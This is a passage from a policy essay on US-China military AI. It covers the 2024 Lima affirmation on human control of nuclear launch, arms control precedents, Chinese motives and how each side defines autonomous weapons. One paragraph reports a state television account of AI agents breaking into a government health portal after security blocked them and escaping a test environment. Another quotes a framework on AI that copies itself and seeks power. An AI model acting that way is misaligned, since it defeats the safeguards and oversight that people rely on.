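The reply is that the nuclear decision is less urgent than it looks. A country with submarines at sea or missiles on trucks can absorb an attack, establish what happened and respond hours later. A ship under missile attack can't. Because of the Earth's curvature, a radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres only once it is within about 28 kilometres. The missile covers that distance in about 90 seconds at 300 metres per second, or about 30 seconds at 900. The crew must fire well before it arrives, and may lose the ship if they wait for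 certainty. On this view, governments keep a human in the nuclear decision because waiting does little harm, so the practice is not evidence that they will do the same where waiting is dangerous.

This argument holds for the ship but only partly for nuclear weapons. Missiles in fixed silos may not survive an attack, so a leader who waits could lose them. Kimball wants nuclear powers to abandon plans for prompt counterattack, and he would have no reason to ask if they were all content to wait. Delay is therefore risky for an American president too, but the United States still keeps humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

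The ship example only rules out requiring a person to approve every shot. Without slowing the ship's response, the captain can still decide beforehand when to switch on the automatic mode and which part of the sky it covers. Many other military decisions, such as approving tomorrow's list of targets, allow hours. Kendall's argument from speed has little force there, unless the enemy is choosing targets so much faster that a delay of hours would lose the battle.

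### What earlier statements led to

Sullivan hoped in Lima to start with basic principles and "build from there". The Cold War gives some reason to think this can work. On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals. The White House called it a "limited but practical step forward" and hoped that wider agreements would follow (*White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, 1963). The two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty 46 days later, outlawing nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. *Milestones in U.S.-Russian Arms Control* (U.S. Mission Geneva, 2012) describes that treaty in turn as a precursor to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

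The order of events is misleading, though. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that the test-ban talks had begun in October 1958, almost five years before the hotline. They stalled over inspections. Underground tests are hard to tell from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Kennedy would accept as few as five or six visits a year, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would allow no more than three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have found out how weak his country was.

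The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both leaders a stronger reason to agree on a test ban. Private letters and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy improved the mood. The negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspectors, and they finished in 12 days, according to JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The hotline and the treaty both seem to have come from the crisis, with little sign that one led to the other. The United States and China signed a hotline agreement in April 1998, according to FAS, but no limits on their arsenals followed.

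The narrow ban also did not lead quickly to a complete one. Underground testing went on for three more decades. A treaty banning all tests was finished in 1996 but had still not entered into force when the Arms Control Association published *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Burr and Montford conclude that the 1963 treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine.

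The American debate of 1963 also included an argument from competition. That April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, insisted that the United States could keep its superiority "only through an energetic test program in all environments". They accepted the treaty once the White House had met their conditions on further testing and on monitoring other countries' tests. Their argument did not prevent a limit on testing, but it helped determine what the limit covered.

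The negotiators of the 1963 test ban reached agreement by limiting it to tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. In 1958, a conference of experts had estimated that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton. The Lima affirmation is also narrow, but its narrowness doesn't make it easier to verify, and Sullivan admits that counting algorithms is much harder than counting missiles. A next step on military AI modelled on the 1963 treaty would have to be a limit whose violation a rival could detect.

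The November 1985 statement is closer to Lima in form. In Geneva, Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The National Security Archive (2005) notes that the summit produced no major treaty and few people at the time saw it as a breakthrough. Two years later the two men signed a treaty abolishing their intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and a treaty cutting long-range weapons followed in 1991.

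But the famous Geneva sentence was part of a wider push for arms control that was absent at Lima. In the same joint statement (Reagan Library, 1985), the leaders agreed to speed up arms talks already in progress, endorsed the principle of 50% cuts and promised to agree on verification. Gorbachev had taken office only eight months earlier and was eager for deep reductions. Geneva was also the first of four summits in three years, according to *Geneva to Moscow 1985-8*.

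Something close to a controlled test came on 3 January 2022, when the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France issued the same sentence, word for word (Gittings (2022), in *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States*). Former energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn welcomed it as "an important foundation" for reducing nuclear risk (Moniz and Nunn (2022), in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement*). Kimball (2022) asked whether the five had the will to act on it.

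They did not. About 100,000 Russian troops were already at Ukraine's border when the five governments made their pledge, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UN Security Council Members Pledge to Avoid Nuclear War*. Russia invaded seven weeks later. The last treaty capping American and Russian arsenals expired in early 2026. At that year's review conference, according to Kimball, the same five governments removed every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations.

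The same eleven words came before deep cuts in one case and before a collapse of arms control in the other, so the words can't explain the difference. In 1985 the leaders wanted an agreement and had negotiators at work on one. For its first year and a half, the Lima affirmation looked more like the 2022 statement. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, and China raised AI as an area for cooperation, but CNAS reports that no talks came of it. That may have changed with Bessent's announcement in November 2026, covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, a wider agreement has followed the narrow one, whether or not Lima helped to bring it about.

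### The claim that survives

The Lima affirmation supports placing the burden of proof on an official who says that competition rules out a particular limit. China's refusal of a human-control limit is not enough to show that it will keep refusing, and a short deadline is not enough to justify removing the human. The official therefore has to show, for that specific limit, what the United States would lose by waiting for a person and why China would refuse the same rule or could break it without being detected.

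## Whether Beijing fears losing control of military AI

In the payoff table, a country restrains itself whatever its rival does if it expects *c*, the harm from accidents, to exceed the advantage of automating. If the Chinese government feared losing control of its own military AI, it would expect *c* to be high and might accept limits on drones or missile defence as well as on nuclear launch. That would weaken the competition argument well beyond the nuclear case, which its defenders can easily concede. If Xi accepted the Lima sentence for some other reason, we can infer much less from it.

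Strictly, loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Chinese writers who warn about AI getting out of control often mean something less dramatic, such as a targeting program malfunctioning, or a war escalating faster than leaders can follow even though every machine is working as intended. Both are reasons to keep a person in charge, and someone can fear either without believing that AI will ever resist being switched off.

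### Four motives and what they predict

At least four motives could have led Xi to accept the sentence, and each should leave different evidence behind.

| Possible motive | Evidence it predicts |
|---|---|
| Fear that AI will escape human control | Chinese specialists warn one another about their own systems; domestic rules demand safeguards; the military gives up or delays some projects |
| The Communist Party's wish to keep command of its forces | Texts name the Party or its leader as the human who must decide; warnings cover disobedient officers as well as machines |
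| Fear of what American AI might do | Texts dwell on American systems; Beijing seeks limits on AI that could find or destroy its nuclear forces |
| A wish to look responsible at no cost | Vague statements, mostly for foreigners; no checks; no change in what the military builds |

The motives can coexist, and the first two may be hard to separate in a one-party state. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) lists as one of the Party's fears that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control".

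A wish to keep command can also favour machines over people. A leader who doubts his generals might prefer software that follows orders, as the NSCAI commissioners noted about nuclear launch. The fourth motive is the hardest to rule out, because a frightened government and a cynical one would probably both begin with a statement that requires them to give up nothing. The best evidence is therefore what Chinese officials and officers write for each other, and anything they have given up.

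### What government documents say

The oldest of the three main documents is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in 2023. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the initiative and a separate position paper propose that all countries, especially major ones, take "a prudent and responsible approach" to military AI. Neither this wording nor the similar clause in the American readout from Lima identifies loss of control as the danger.

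On 9 September 2024, two months before the Lima meeting, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published technical guidance to implement the initiative, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, this version already listed, as an extreme scenario, AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control.

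Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, goes further. In *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, an article for the state-run China Daily, Jiang (2025) quotes a passage saying that AI might suddenly become much more intelligent, copy itself and seek power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control". Sheehan and Singer point to a new appendix on trustworthy AI, which puts loss of control first and calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages. The framework also suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

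This is some of the best evidence for the first motive, because the framework seems aimed mainly at a domestic audience. There is an official English translation, but the regulator released the framework at China's annual cybersecurity week and took a different AI initiative to the UN a week later. The first version also led to domestic standards, some of which have taken effect, and a government that cared only about its image abroad would not need them.

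The framework is limited as evidence about weapons, though. It is non-binding guidance for companies, ministries and standards bodies. It covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer expect control over politically sensitive content to remain the top priority. The standards already in force deal with labelling AI-generated content, not circuit breakers.

The government's arms control white paper of November 2025 deals with weapons directly. The English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs requires humans to take ultimate responsibility and all relevant weapons systems to be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". An unauthorised action could be a drone choosing its own target or an officer firing without orders, so the phrase fits either motive. The word "relevant" lets Beijing decide which weapons the principle covers.

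The white paper also states that people, not weapons, should decide the outcome of a war. Mao wrote much the same in the 1930s, so this is weak evidence of a new worry about AI. The passage then states that China will not join any AI arms race, but commits it to modernising its forces in line with "global military revolution trends".

### Warnings from inside the military

Researchers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Communist Party's armed force, publish a great deal in Chinese for other specialists. An early study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) looked at 58 such articles from 2016 to 2020. CSET chose them partly because critics could dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk".

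A later CSET study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), has the most detail on what Chinese authors worry about. Bresnick read 130 articles on AI and future war from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discuss obstacles to using the technology. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, defence industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the others give no affiliation.

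These authors complain that nobody can explain how AI systems reach their conclusions, that enemies can deceive the systems, and that China has little combat data to train them on because it has fought no war in over four decades. One article warns against using unexplainable algorithms in nuclear command and early warning. Another warns that humans may never fully control AI systems, which could endanger society. Only two of the twenty examples Bresnick lists come under controllability. He picked the examples as illustrations, so the count is a rough guide, but the authors seem to worry much more about AI failing than about losing control of it.

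The worries of the Chinese writers Bresnick discusses are probably sincere, because they were writing for Chinese colleagues and criticising the PLA's capabilities in print can harm a career. But Bresnick does not claim that they influence policy, and most of them still want China to build military AI systems, which they see as its best chance of beating a stronger opponent.

Chinese specialists also worried about escalation before Lima. Bresnick reviewed more than 50 Chinese articles for *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (September 2024), and almost every article that dealt with escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, expected large-scale military AI to make crises more uncertain and harder to control, and others feared that a conventional clash could turn nuclear.

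Official PLA guidance from 2013 treats measured escalation as a useful way to get political results, and Chinese strategists have tended to be confident that they can manage a conventional crisis. An author who says that AI undermines this confidence is contradicting doctrine, which a propagandist would have little reason to do. However, Bresnick saw no sign that Beijing was about to change its guidance. His two studies may also draw on many of the same articles, so they are best treated as one body of evidence.

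The PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, is closer to the leadership. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a Japanese army colonel, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023, 132 of which dealt with the military use of AI. Some of these warn that unmanned weapons could act against their operators' intentions or kill civilians indiscriminately, and urge commanders to keep a human in the loop.

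In other articles in the same newspaper, writers look forward to handing much more over to AI. In one forecast, AI first advises commanders, then writes whole operational plans, and finally dominates battlefield decisions. Its supporters note that AI already beats most people in difficult exams and think it could surpass most commanders too. Takagi concludes that the PLA understands the dangers and is going ahead because it expects AI to produce new forms of war in which many of today's problems no longer matter.

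### Which human should decide

If the Party's main concern were its own authority, its military newspaper, PLA Daily, might be expected to say so when explaining why machines should not command. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, tested this on more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. He searched for Chinese keywords and phrases, and counted an article as defending human command if it explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander.

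The number of such articles rose 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so the increase mostly reflects the newspaper's greater coverage of the subject. The newspaper has kept repeating its position even as its enthusiasm for AI has grown.

The newspaper's stated reasons are mostly professional. Articles argue that only a human commander can bear the responsibility for war, and operational arguments outnumber arguments about Party control by more than twenty to one. This appears to count against the second motive, but Lim warns against reading too much into the ratio, because officers who defend the commander's role in operational language may also be defending their own standing against political interference. The ratio comes from a keyword count, which measures the arguments the newspaper makes but not necessarily the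 motives behind them.

The newspaper's position looks strange given how Xi has treated those commanders. In 2022 he appointed six other members to the Central Military Commission, the Party body that runs the armed forces. After the investigations announced in January 2026, only one of the six remained, and he had spent his career in discipline inspection. Lim discusses an argument by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul that China's leaders distrust the chain of command and may want AI to make up for weak and inexperienced officers. Lim finds almost no support for this idea in the PLA Daily, but the newspaper could hardly report that Xi trusted AI more than his generals, even if he did.

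The wish to keep command therefore favors human control over nuclear weapons but may favor automation at lower levels. Xi himself makes the final decision on nuclear use, and he has strong reason to keep it. Lower-level decisions fall to officers he may not trust, and replacing them with software that reports directly to headquarters could strengthen his hold over the army. If Xi agreed to the Lima sentence on nuclear launch because he wanted to keep command, his agreement gives little reason to expect him to accept a similar limit on drones.

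### Fear of American AI

Chinese nuclear experts who write about American AI worry mostly about China's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, describes a fear in Beijing that the United States could use AI surveillance to locate Chinese launchers on land and at sea, then destroy them with precise nuclear or conventional missiles. AI could also improve American missile defences, which would then have to stop only the few Chinese missiles that survived.

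China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* cites a 2021 PLA Daily commentary, which warned that drone swarms could penetrate air defences and attack China's nuclear forces first, replacing mutual vulnerability with "unilaterally assured destruction". It also cites researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, who thought that cyberattacks using AI could paralyse nuclear systems so quickly that a country might feel pressed to use its weapons while it still could.

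Other Chinese experts think the threat is exaggerated. They point out that drones carrying conventional explosives cannot easily destroy hardened silos, and that nobody could deploy enough underwater drones to search a wide stretch of ocean for submarines.

These fears are real, but the Lima sentence does almost nothing about them. An American AI system could find every Chinese submarine without deciding to use nuclear weapons. If fear of American AI had been the main motive, Beijing would be expected to have pressed for limits on surveillance and targeting, but neither readout shows any sign that it did. The sentence does address one part of this fear. Yuan notes that neither side can easily predict what the other's AI will do, because nobody can see how it reasons. China would therefore benefit from an American promise that no such system will decide on a launch. But Washington had already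 made that promise publicly in 2022, so Beijing didn't need to offer anything in return for it.

Chinese state media mix this fear with the more general one. In the October 2026 state television feature, Chen describes an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health data portal in June after security measures had blocked it, and other OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in July. The companies and the military in his main examples are American, but he also presents the danger as shared by quoting the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who says that no country wants AI to take over. Viewers could conclude either that AI is dangerous or that Americans are careless with it.

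### What the experts had agreed before Lima

American and Chinese specialists had discussed AI and nuclear weapons privately for years before Biden and Xi met in Lima. The most important talks that we know of were between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They began in October 2019 and had gone through eleven rounds by January 2025, when several participants described them at a public Brookings event, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

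At the start of the dialogue, each team wrote memos on how it thought AI could fail. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue, said the memos were useful because they let each team see that the other understood the technology. A country that thinks its rival is unaware of the dangers expects it to rush, and so has a reason to cut corners itself. This matters for the competition argument because part of the pressure to race comes from beliefs about the rival's recklessness, which can be wrong.

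The teams later worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed war games for the dialogue, wrote scenarios about accidents without revealing which country had caused them, so that nobody had to defend their own side. Some involved nuclear use from early on. When the participants met in person, she could mix Americans and Chinese on the same team. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that nobody wanted events to get out of control, and that almost everyone repeatedly stressed the need for a human in the loop.

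Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, written shortly before the official talks in Geneva in the spring of 2024, reports that both teams agreed humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. This is close to what Biden and Xi affirmed in November. The teams had also agreed that weapons using AI should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", which covers conventional weapons but does not define "appropriate".

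Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official under Biden who led the American team in the dialogue, said he was proud that the two presidents had endorsed the nuclear principle. The dialogue may have helped by showing Chinese officials that their own experts accepted the idea. But American officials had been making the same request directly since 2023, so Xi could have agreed to it without the dialogue. The Chinese speakers at the January event were scholars from Tsinghua and a Shanghai institute, and people who spend years in such talks are likely to be more worried about AI than the average PLA officer.

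The Chinese participants were also more doubtful than the Americans about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human thinking in every area. Dong Ting of Tsinghua attributed this to a Chinese view of intelligence as something that grows through experience, and to a focus on practical uses. This doubt is hard to reconcile with the passage in Framework 2.0 about self-aware machines competing with humanity. The Chinese participants seem to have been thinking mainly about accidents and escalation, which a machine can cause without a will of its own.

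### Xi at the White House

On a visit to Washington on 24 September 2026, Xi himself said that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). His remark was about AI in general, so it went well beyond the 2024 affirmation on nuclear use, although it did not mention weapons.

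Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. The contrast flattered Xi, who could appear responsible in front of the world's press without announcing anything that would slow a Chinese laboratory or weapons programme. Xi's remark is therefore what we would expect from the fourth motive, though a genuinely worried leader might well have said the same.

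Chen reports that the two governments agreed to hold another round of talks on AI in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Using the channel would mean telling a rival about an embarrassing accident, perhaps during a crisis, so it could eventually provide better evidence of Beijing's fears than a speech. Some Chinese commentators expected little from the talks. A columnist quoted by Asia Times in July predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and accused Washington of wanting global rules that would keep other countries behind. Someone who believes that accusation has a reason to resist limits even if they fear AI.

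### The weapons China is building

The Chinese military is spending heavily on the technology that its own writers warn about. Xi told the Party congress in 2022 to speed up the development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". CSET analysed 2,857 AI-related Chinese defence contract notices from 2023 and 2024. According to Yuan, the PLA's projects include robot dogs running on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uncrewed land, air and sea vehicles, and software that helps commanders make decisions. Bresnick also lists neural networks that guide missiles and hypersonic glide vehicles.

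Some of this work resembles what Chinese experts fear from the United States. Yuan cites a study that found China has placed sensors in the oceans and in space, aiming eventually to track American submarines around the world. The PLA Daily articles that Takagi read describe groups of autonomous weapons that would wait in the deep sea and attack ships from below. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so such weapons would often have to act without requesting human approval.

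The warnings may still be sincere. American officers also warn about unreliable AI while the Pentagon buys more of it, and a contract for an uncrewed submarine doesn't show how much the navy will let it do alone. But the spending does show that fear of losing control has not stopped China from pursuing autonomy in conventional war. The most persuasive evidence of such fear would be a useful weapon that the PLA had cancelled, delayed or restricted because people might not be able to control it, and public sources offer no clear example.

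Chinese military authors put *c* in the payoff table well above zero, but most seem to think the advantage *a* is larger. This fits the weak version of the competition argument, but not the view that Beijing is indifferent to the danger. Their estimate of *c* could rise after a serious accident.

### How much Lima adds

The Lima sentence is probably not strong evidence that Beijing fears losing control of military AI, because a fearful government would not be much more likely to accept it than an unworried one. In November 2023 Breaking Defense quoted the remark that "even the craziest dictator" would probably agree that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

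Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that before Lima, someone thought there was a 50% chance that fear of losing control had a real influence on Chinese policy. Suppose they also thought Beijing had a 60% chance of accepting the sentence by the end of 2024 if it had this fear, and a 50% chance if it did not. After Lima, they should raise their estimate of the chance that fear mattered from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%.

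A fearful Beijing might promise to keep a person in control of every drone strike with a probability of 20%, and an unworried one with a probability of 2%. If China had made that promise, the same calculation would put the probability that Beijing is fearful at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.02), or about 91%. These figures are invented, but the result depends only on the ratio between the two chances. For a promise that requires Beijing to give up little, that ratio is close to one.

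Sullivan describes a long and difficult negotiation, which suggests that Beijing was less likely to accept the 2024 affirmation than outsiders assume. But the obstacles he describes would have held Beijing back whether or not it feared losing control of military AI, so his account is weak evidence either way.

The Lima statement carries Xi's authority, which the other evidence lacks. The specialists Bresnick cites do not set policy, the Tsinghua scholars spoke for themselves, and the 2024 framework came from a standards committee. In Lima, Xi accepted a specific limit, and China's Foreign Ministry published it. This shows what he was willing to say about nuclear weapons, but very little about why. The case that Chinese specialists fear malfunctions and runaway escalation rests on what they wrote for each other, most of it before November 2024, and the Lima statement does not strengthen it.

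## Why the 2024 agreement stopped at nuclear use

The nuclear limit was the only limit on weapons that both governments published after Lima. There are six common explanations. The two governments had no plan to automate a nuclear launch, so they gave up nothing by agreeing. One leader makes a nuclear decision, while thousands of officers and machines make the decisions in a conventional war. Both militaries wanted autonomy for a possible fight over Taiwan. They define autonomous weapons differently. Beijing had suspended arms control talks in July 2024, and Biden was about to leave office. Some of these explain why the two sides could agree on nuclear launch, but not why they agreed on no other limit.

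### What each side means by an autonomous weapon

China submitted its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) to UN talks in Geneva. The paper divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

1. **Lethality.** It carries a payload sufficient to kill.
2. **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
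3. **Impossibility of termination.** Once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. **Indiscriminate killing.** It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. **Evolution.** It learns from its environment and expands its own abilities beyond what humans expected.

China suggests a treaty banning weapons that have all five, modelled on an existing ban on blinding lasers. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the Geneva talks, noted at the time that China presented the features "as a package", while other states wanted to outlaw any lethal weapon operating completely outside human control. The difference is large. Imagine a swarm of drones that kills everyone it meets and that nobody can recall, but whose software never changes after it leaves the factory. It lacks the fifth feature, so China's proposed ban would not apply to it. (The laws of war already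 forbid such a weapon, because it can't tell soldiers from civilians.)

China considers a highly autonomous weapon acceptable as long as it is "always under human control". China takes this to mean that people can suspend the weapon at any time, that it is reliable and manageable, and that it complies with the laws of war. This standard does not require a person to approve each target, and each country would decide for itself how to regulate these weapons. Gerald Mako of Cambridge argues in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that this leaves China considerable room for weapons that a person merely supervises, including many that it is developing.

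According to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, Chinese delegates to the Geneva talks said in interviews that the definition was not narrow, because technically advanced countries such as the United States might soon have weapons with no human oversight. That fear is reasonable, but it concerns only the second feature. A military would have little use for a weapon that also had the third and fourth, since it could attack its owner's troops.

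The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities from the 2012 version. The vagueness is deliberate, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, which cites a 2016 U.S. statement to the UN that the right level of judgment depends on where and how a military uses the weapon.

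A commander can make the judgement before launch, by deciding that a stretch of sea contains only enemy warships and sending in a weapon that then selects targets among them. The Pentagon calls this weapon autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

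Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the military fields them. They check, among other things, that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended, and that it otherwise breaks off or asks for instructions. Several categories need no such review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised systems that defend ships, bases or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles
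- non-lethal systems, such as jammers, that act only against equipment

The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". When the directive came out, Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that it did not prohibit any particular weapon.

The 2023 directive may change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, dated 5 June 2026, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the directive every year. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hasty revision could curtail human judgement over the use of force. Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to put the directive into law and state its requirements in more detail. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the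 committee's draft would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and records of how the weapon selected its targets.

This is how the Chinese paper and the 2023 directive would treat six cases:

| Weapon or program | China's 2022 paper | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds a target and waits for a person to approve it | Acceptable | Semi-autonomous; no senior review |
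| Ship's missile defence in automatic mode, with a crew that can stop it | Acceptable | Autonomous; no senior review |
| Drone that hunts soldiers by itself, with an operator who can call it off | Acceptable if it obeys the laws of war | Needs senior approval |
| Drone that attacks only radars, out of contact after launch | In neither category | Needs senior approval |
| Weapon with all five features | Banned | No explicit ban, but should fail the review |
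| Program that drafts a list of targets | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

The US and Chinese approaches mostly agree. Neither requires a person to approve each target, and neither applies to decision support. They differ mainly on radar-hunting drones. Israel has had one, the Harpy, since the early 1990s, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. If nobody can recall such a drone, it fails China's test for an acceptable weapon, but it doesn't count as unacceptable either, because it doesn't attack regardless of target. On paper, China is stricter here than the United States, which doesn't require that an operator be able to stop every weapon after launch.

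These differences would make a treaty hard to write, but they can't explain why Biden and Xi did not affirm something vaguer about autonomous weapons. The Lima sentence defines none of its terms, and the two leaders could have left "autonomous weapon" undefined too.

A better sign of reluctance is that China, unlike the United States, did not endorse the Seoul blueprint two months before Lima. But China may have held back partly because of the forum. Mako writes that Beijing has always treated the Geneva talks as the right place to discuss autonomous weapons. Those talks work by consensus, so any state can block a result. China says it supports a binding treaty, but only "when conditions are ripe", meaning once everyone agrees on definitions and scope. That allows Beijing to favour a ban in principle indefinitely. Washington has not pressed Beijing on this, and in November 2025 it voted against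 a UN resolution calling for progress on a treaty, while China abstained.

### Whether either side gave anything up

There is good evidence that the 2024 Lima agreement did not require the United States to give anything up. The US government had already made a broader pledge in 2022. In 2023, members of Congress from both parties tried to pass a law barring AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, and the Senate committee included such a ban in its June 2026 draft.

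The Arms Control Association reports that the same committee left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting. American legislators thus set almost the same limit as Biden and Xi had, covering the decision to launch but not the work that leads up to it. The narrow scope of the Lima sentence may reflect American preferences as much as Chinese resistance.

There is less evidence on China, because Beijing publishes little about how it commands its nuclear forces. Its declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, which should make a fast automated launch less attractive to it than to a country that planned to strike early. Some Chinese specialists had also warned colleagues against using unexplainable algorithms in nuclear command. Xi therefore had little reason to want an automated launch, although this evidence doesn't prove that the PLA had no plan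 for one.

So the governments probably gave up nothing, which helps explain why they could agree. But it doesn't explain why they stopped at nuclear use, since they could have made other promises that required no concessions, such as never letting a machine decide to invade a country.

### One leader and thousands of operators

A nuclear launch is a single decision that belongs to the national leader in both countries, so Biden and Xi were each making a promise about their own conduct. They needed no new training, equipment or orders to keep it, and nobody below them could break it by accident, at least while the existing safeguards worked.

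In conventional war, by contrast, a lieutenant may set a drone's search area, an engineer may change its software overnight, and a jammed radio link may leave it to act alone. The Pentagon needed a directive of more than twenty pages to apply even the loose standard of "appropriate" judgement. It covers screens that operators can understand, tests against an enemy who adapts, training, protection against tampering, and new reviews whenever a weapon's software or targets change substantially. A rule shared with China would need something similar in both armed forces, or it would depend on thousands of people interpreting one sentence the same way.

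This is a strong reason for the two leaders to begin with nuclear weapons. It applies much less to the decision to start a war, which leaders also make themselves.

### Taiwan and the suspended arms talks

Taiwan is the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China, and both militaries have clear reasons to want autonomous weapons there. Waiting for a human decision is most dangerous when communications are jammed and a ship faces more missiles than its crew can handle one at a time, and each side would try to impose those conditions on the other in the strait.

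Both governments had left themselves free to use military AI in a war over Taiwan. In its 2022 paper, China warned that general prohibitions could undermine countries' "legitimate defense capabilities", and the Pentagon does not require senior review for systems that automatically defend ships and bases. But countries with no interest in Taiwan take similar positions, and neither government's readout of the Lima meeting connects Taiwan with AI. The military explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from what the two sides wanted to keep. There is no direct evidence that military concerns determined what Biden and Xi discussed.

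Taiwan's effect on diplomacy is better documented. American and Chinese officials met on 6 November 2023 for their first nuclear arms control talks in five years. Washington wanted another round, but on 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that Beijing would hold off because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan (Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*). The sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere", according to the statement quoted in DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). The State Department replied that China was following Russia's lead by refusing to discuss arms control while it had other disputes with the United States (AFP's *US regrets China decision to suspend arms talks* (2024)).

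Arms sales may not have been the only reason. *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US* (Kulacki, 2024) points to the rest of Lin's explanation and to disappointing results in both official and unofficial talks. American officials had wanted China to be more open about its nuclear forces, and an editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster, called the Chinese build-up "opaque". A country with far fewer warheads than its rival has a reason to be secretive, because a rival that knows where the warheads are can try to destroy them.

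The suspension helps explain why the Lima affirmation came with no data exchange, inspections or follow-up meeting, but it is a poor explanation for the choice of subject. If Beijing was refusing to discuss nuclear arms, nuclear weapons should have been the hardest topic in Lima and drones an easier one, yet the affirmation covered nuclear weapons and not drones.

Beijing also accepted the sentence without getting what it had asked for in July. In the American readout that Pekingnology reprints, Biden reaffirmed the Six Assurances, American promises to Taiwan from 1982 that include not consulting Beijing about arms sales to the island. Evidently China was willing to agree to a short statement of principle while boycotting the arms control process. A broader agreement on conventional weapons would have needed defence officials to meet and work through details, which would have looked much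 more like the talks China had just stopped.

### A president with two months left

Biden was about to leave office, which gave both sides a reason to keep the agreement simple. His officials had no time to negotiate definitions, and Xi could not know whether Trump would honour the result. According to the Chinese readout, Biden offered more communication "during the transition period" and both men wanted a smooth transition, so the handover was on their minds. Xi may also have preferred to save any larger concession for Trump, who could give him something in return.

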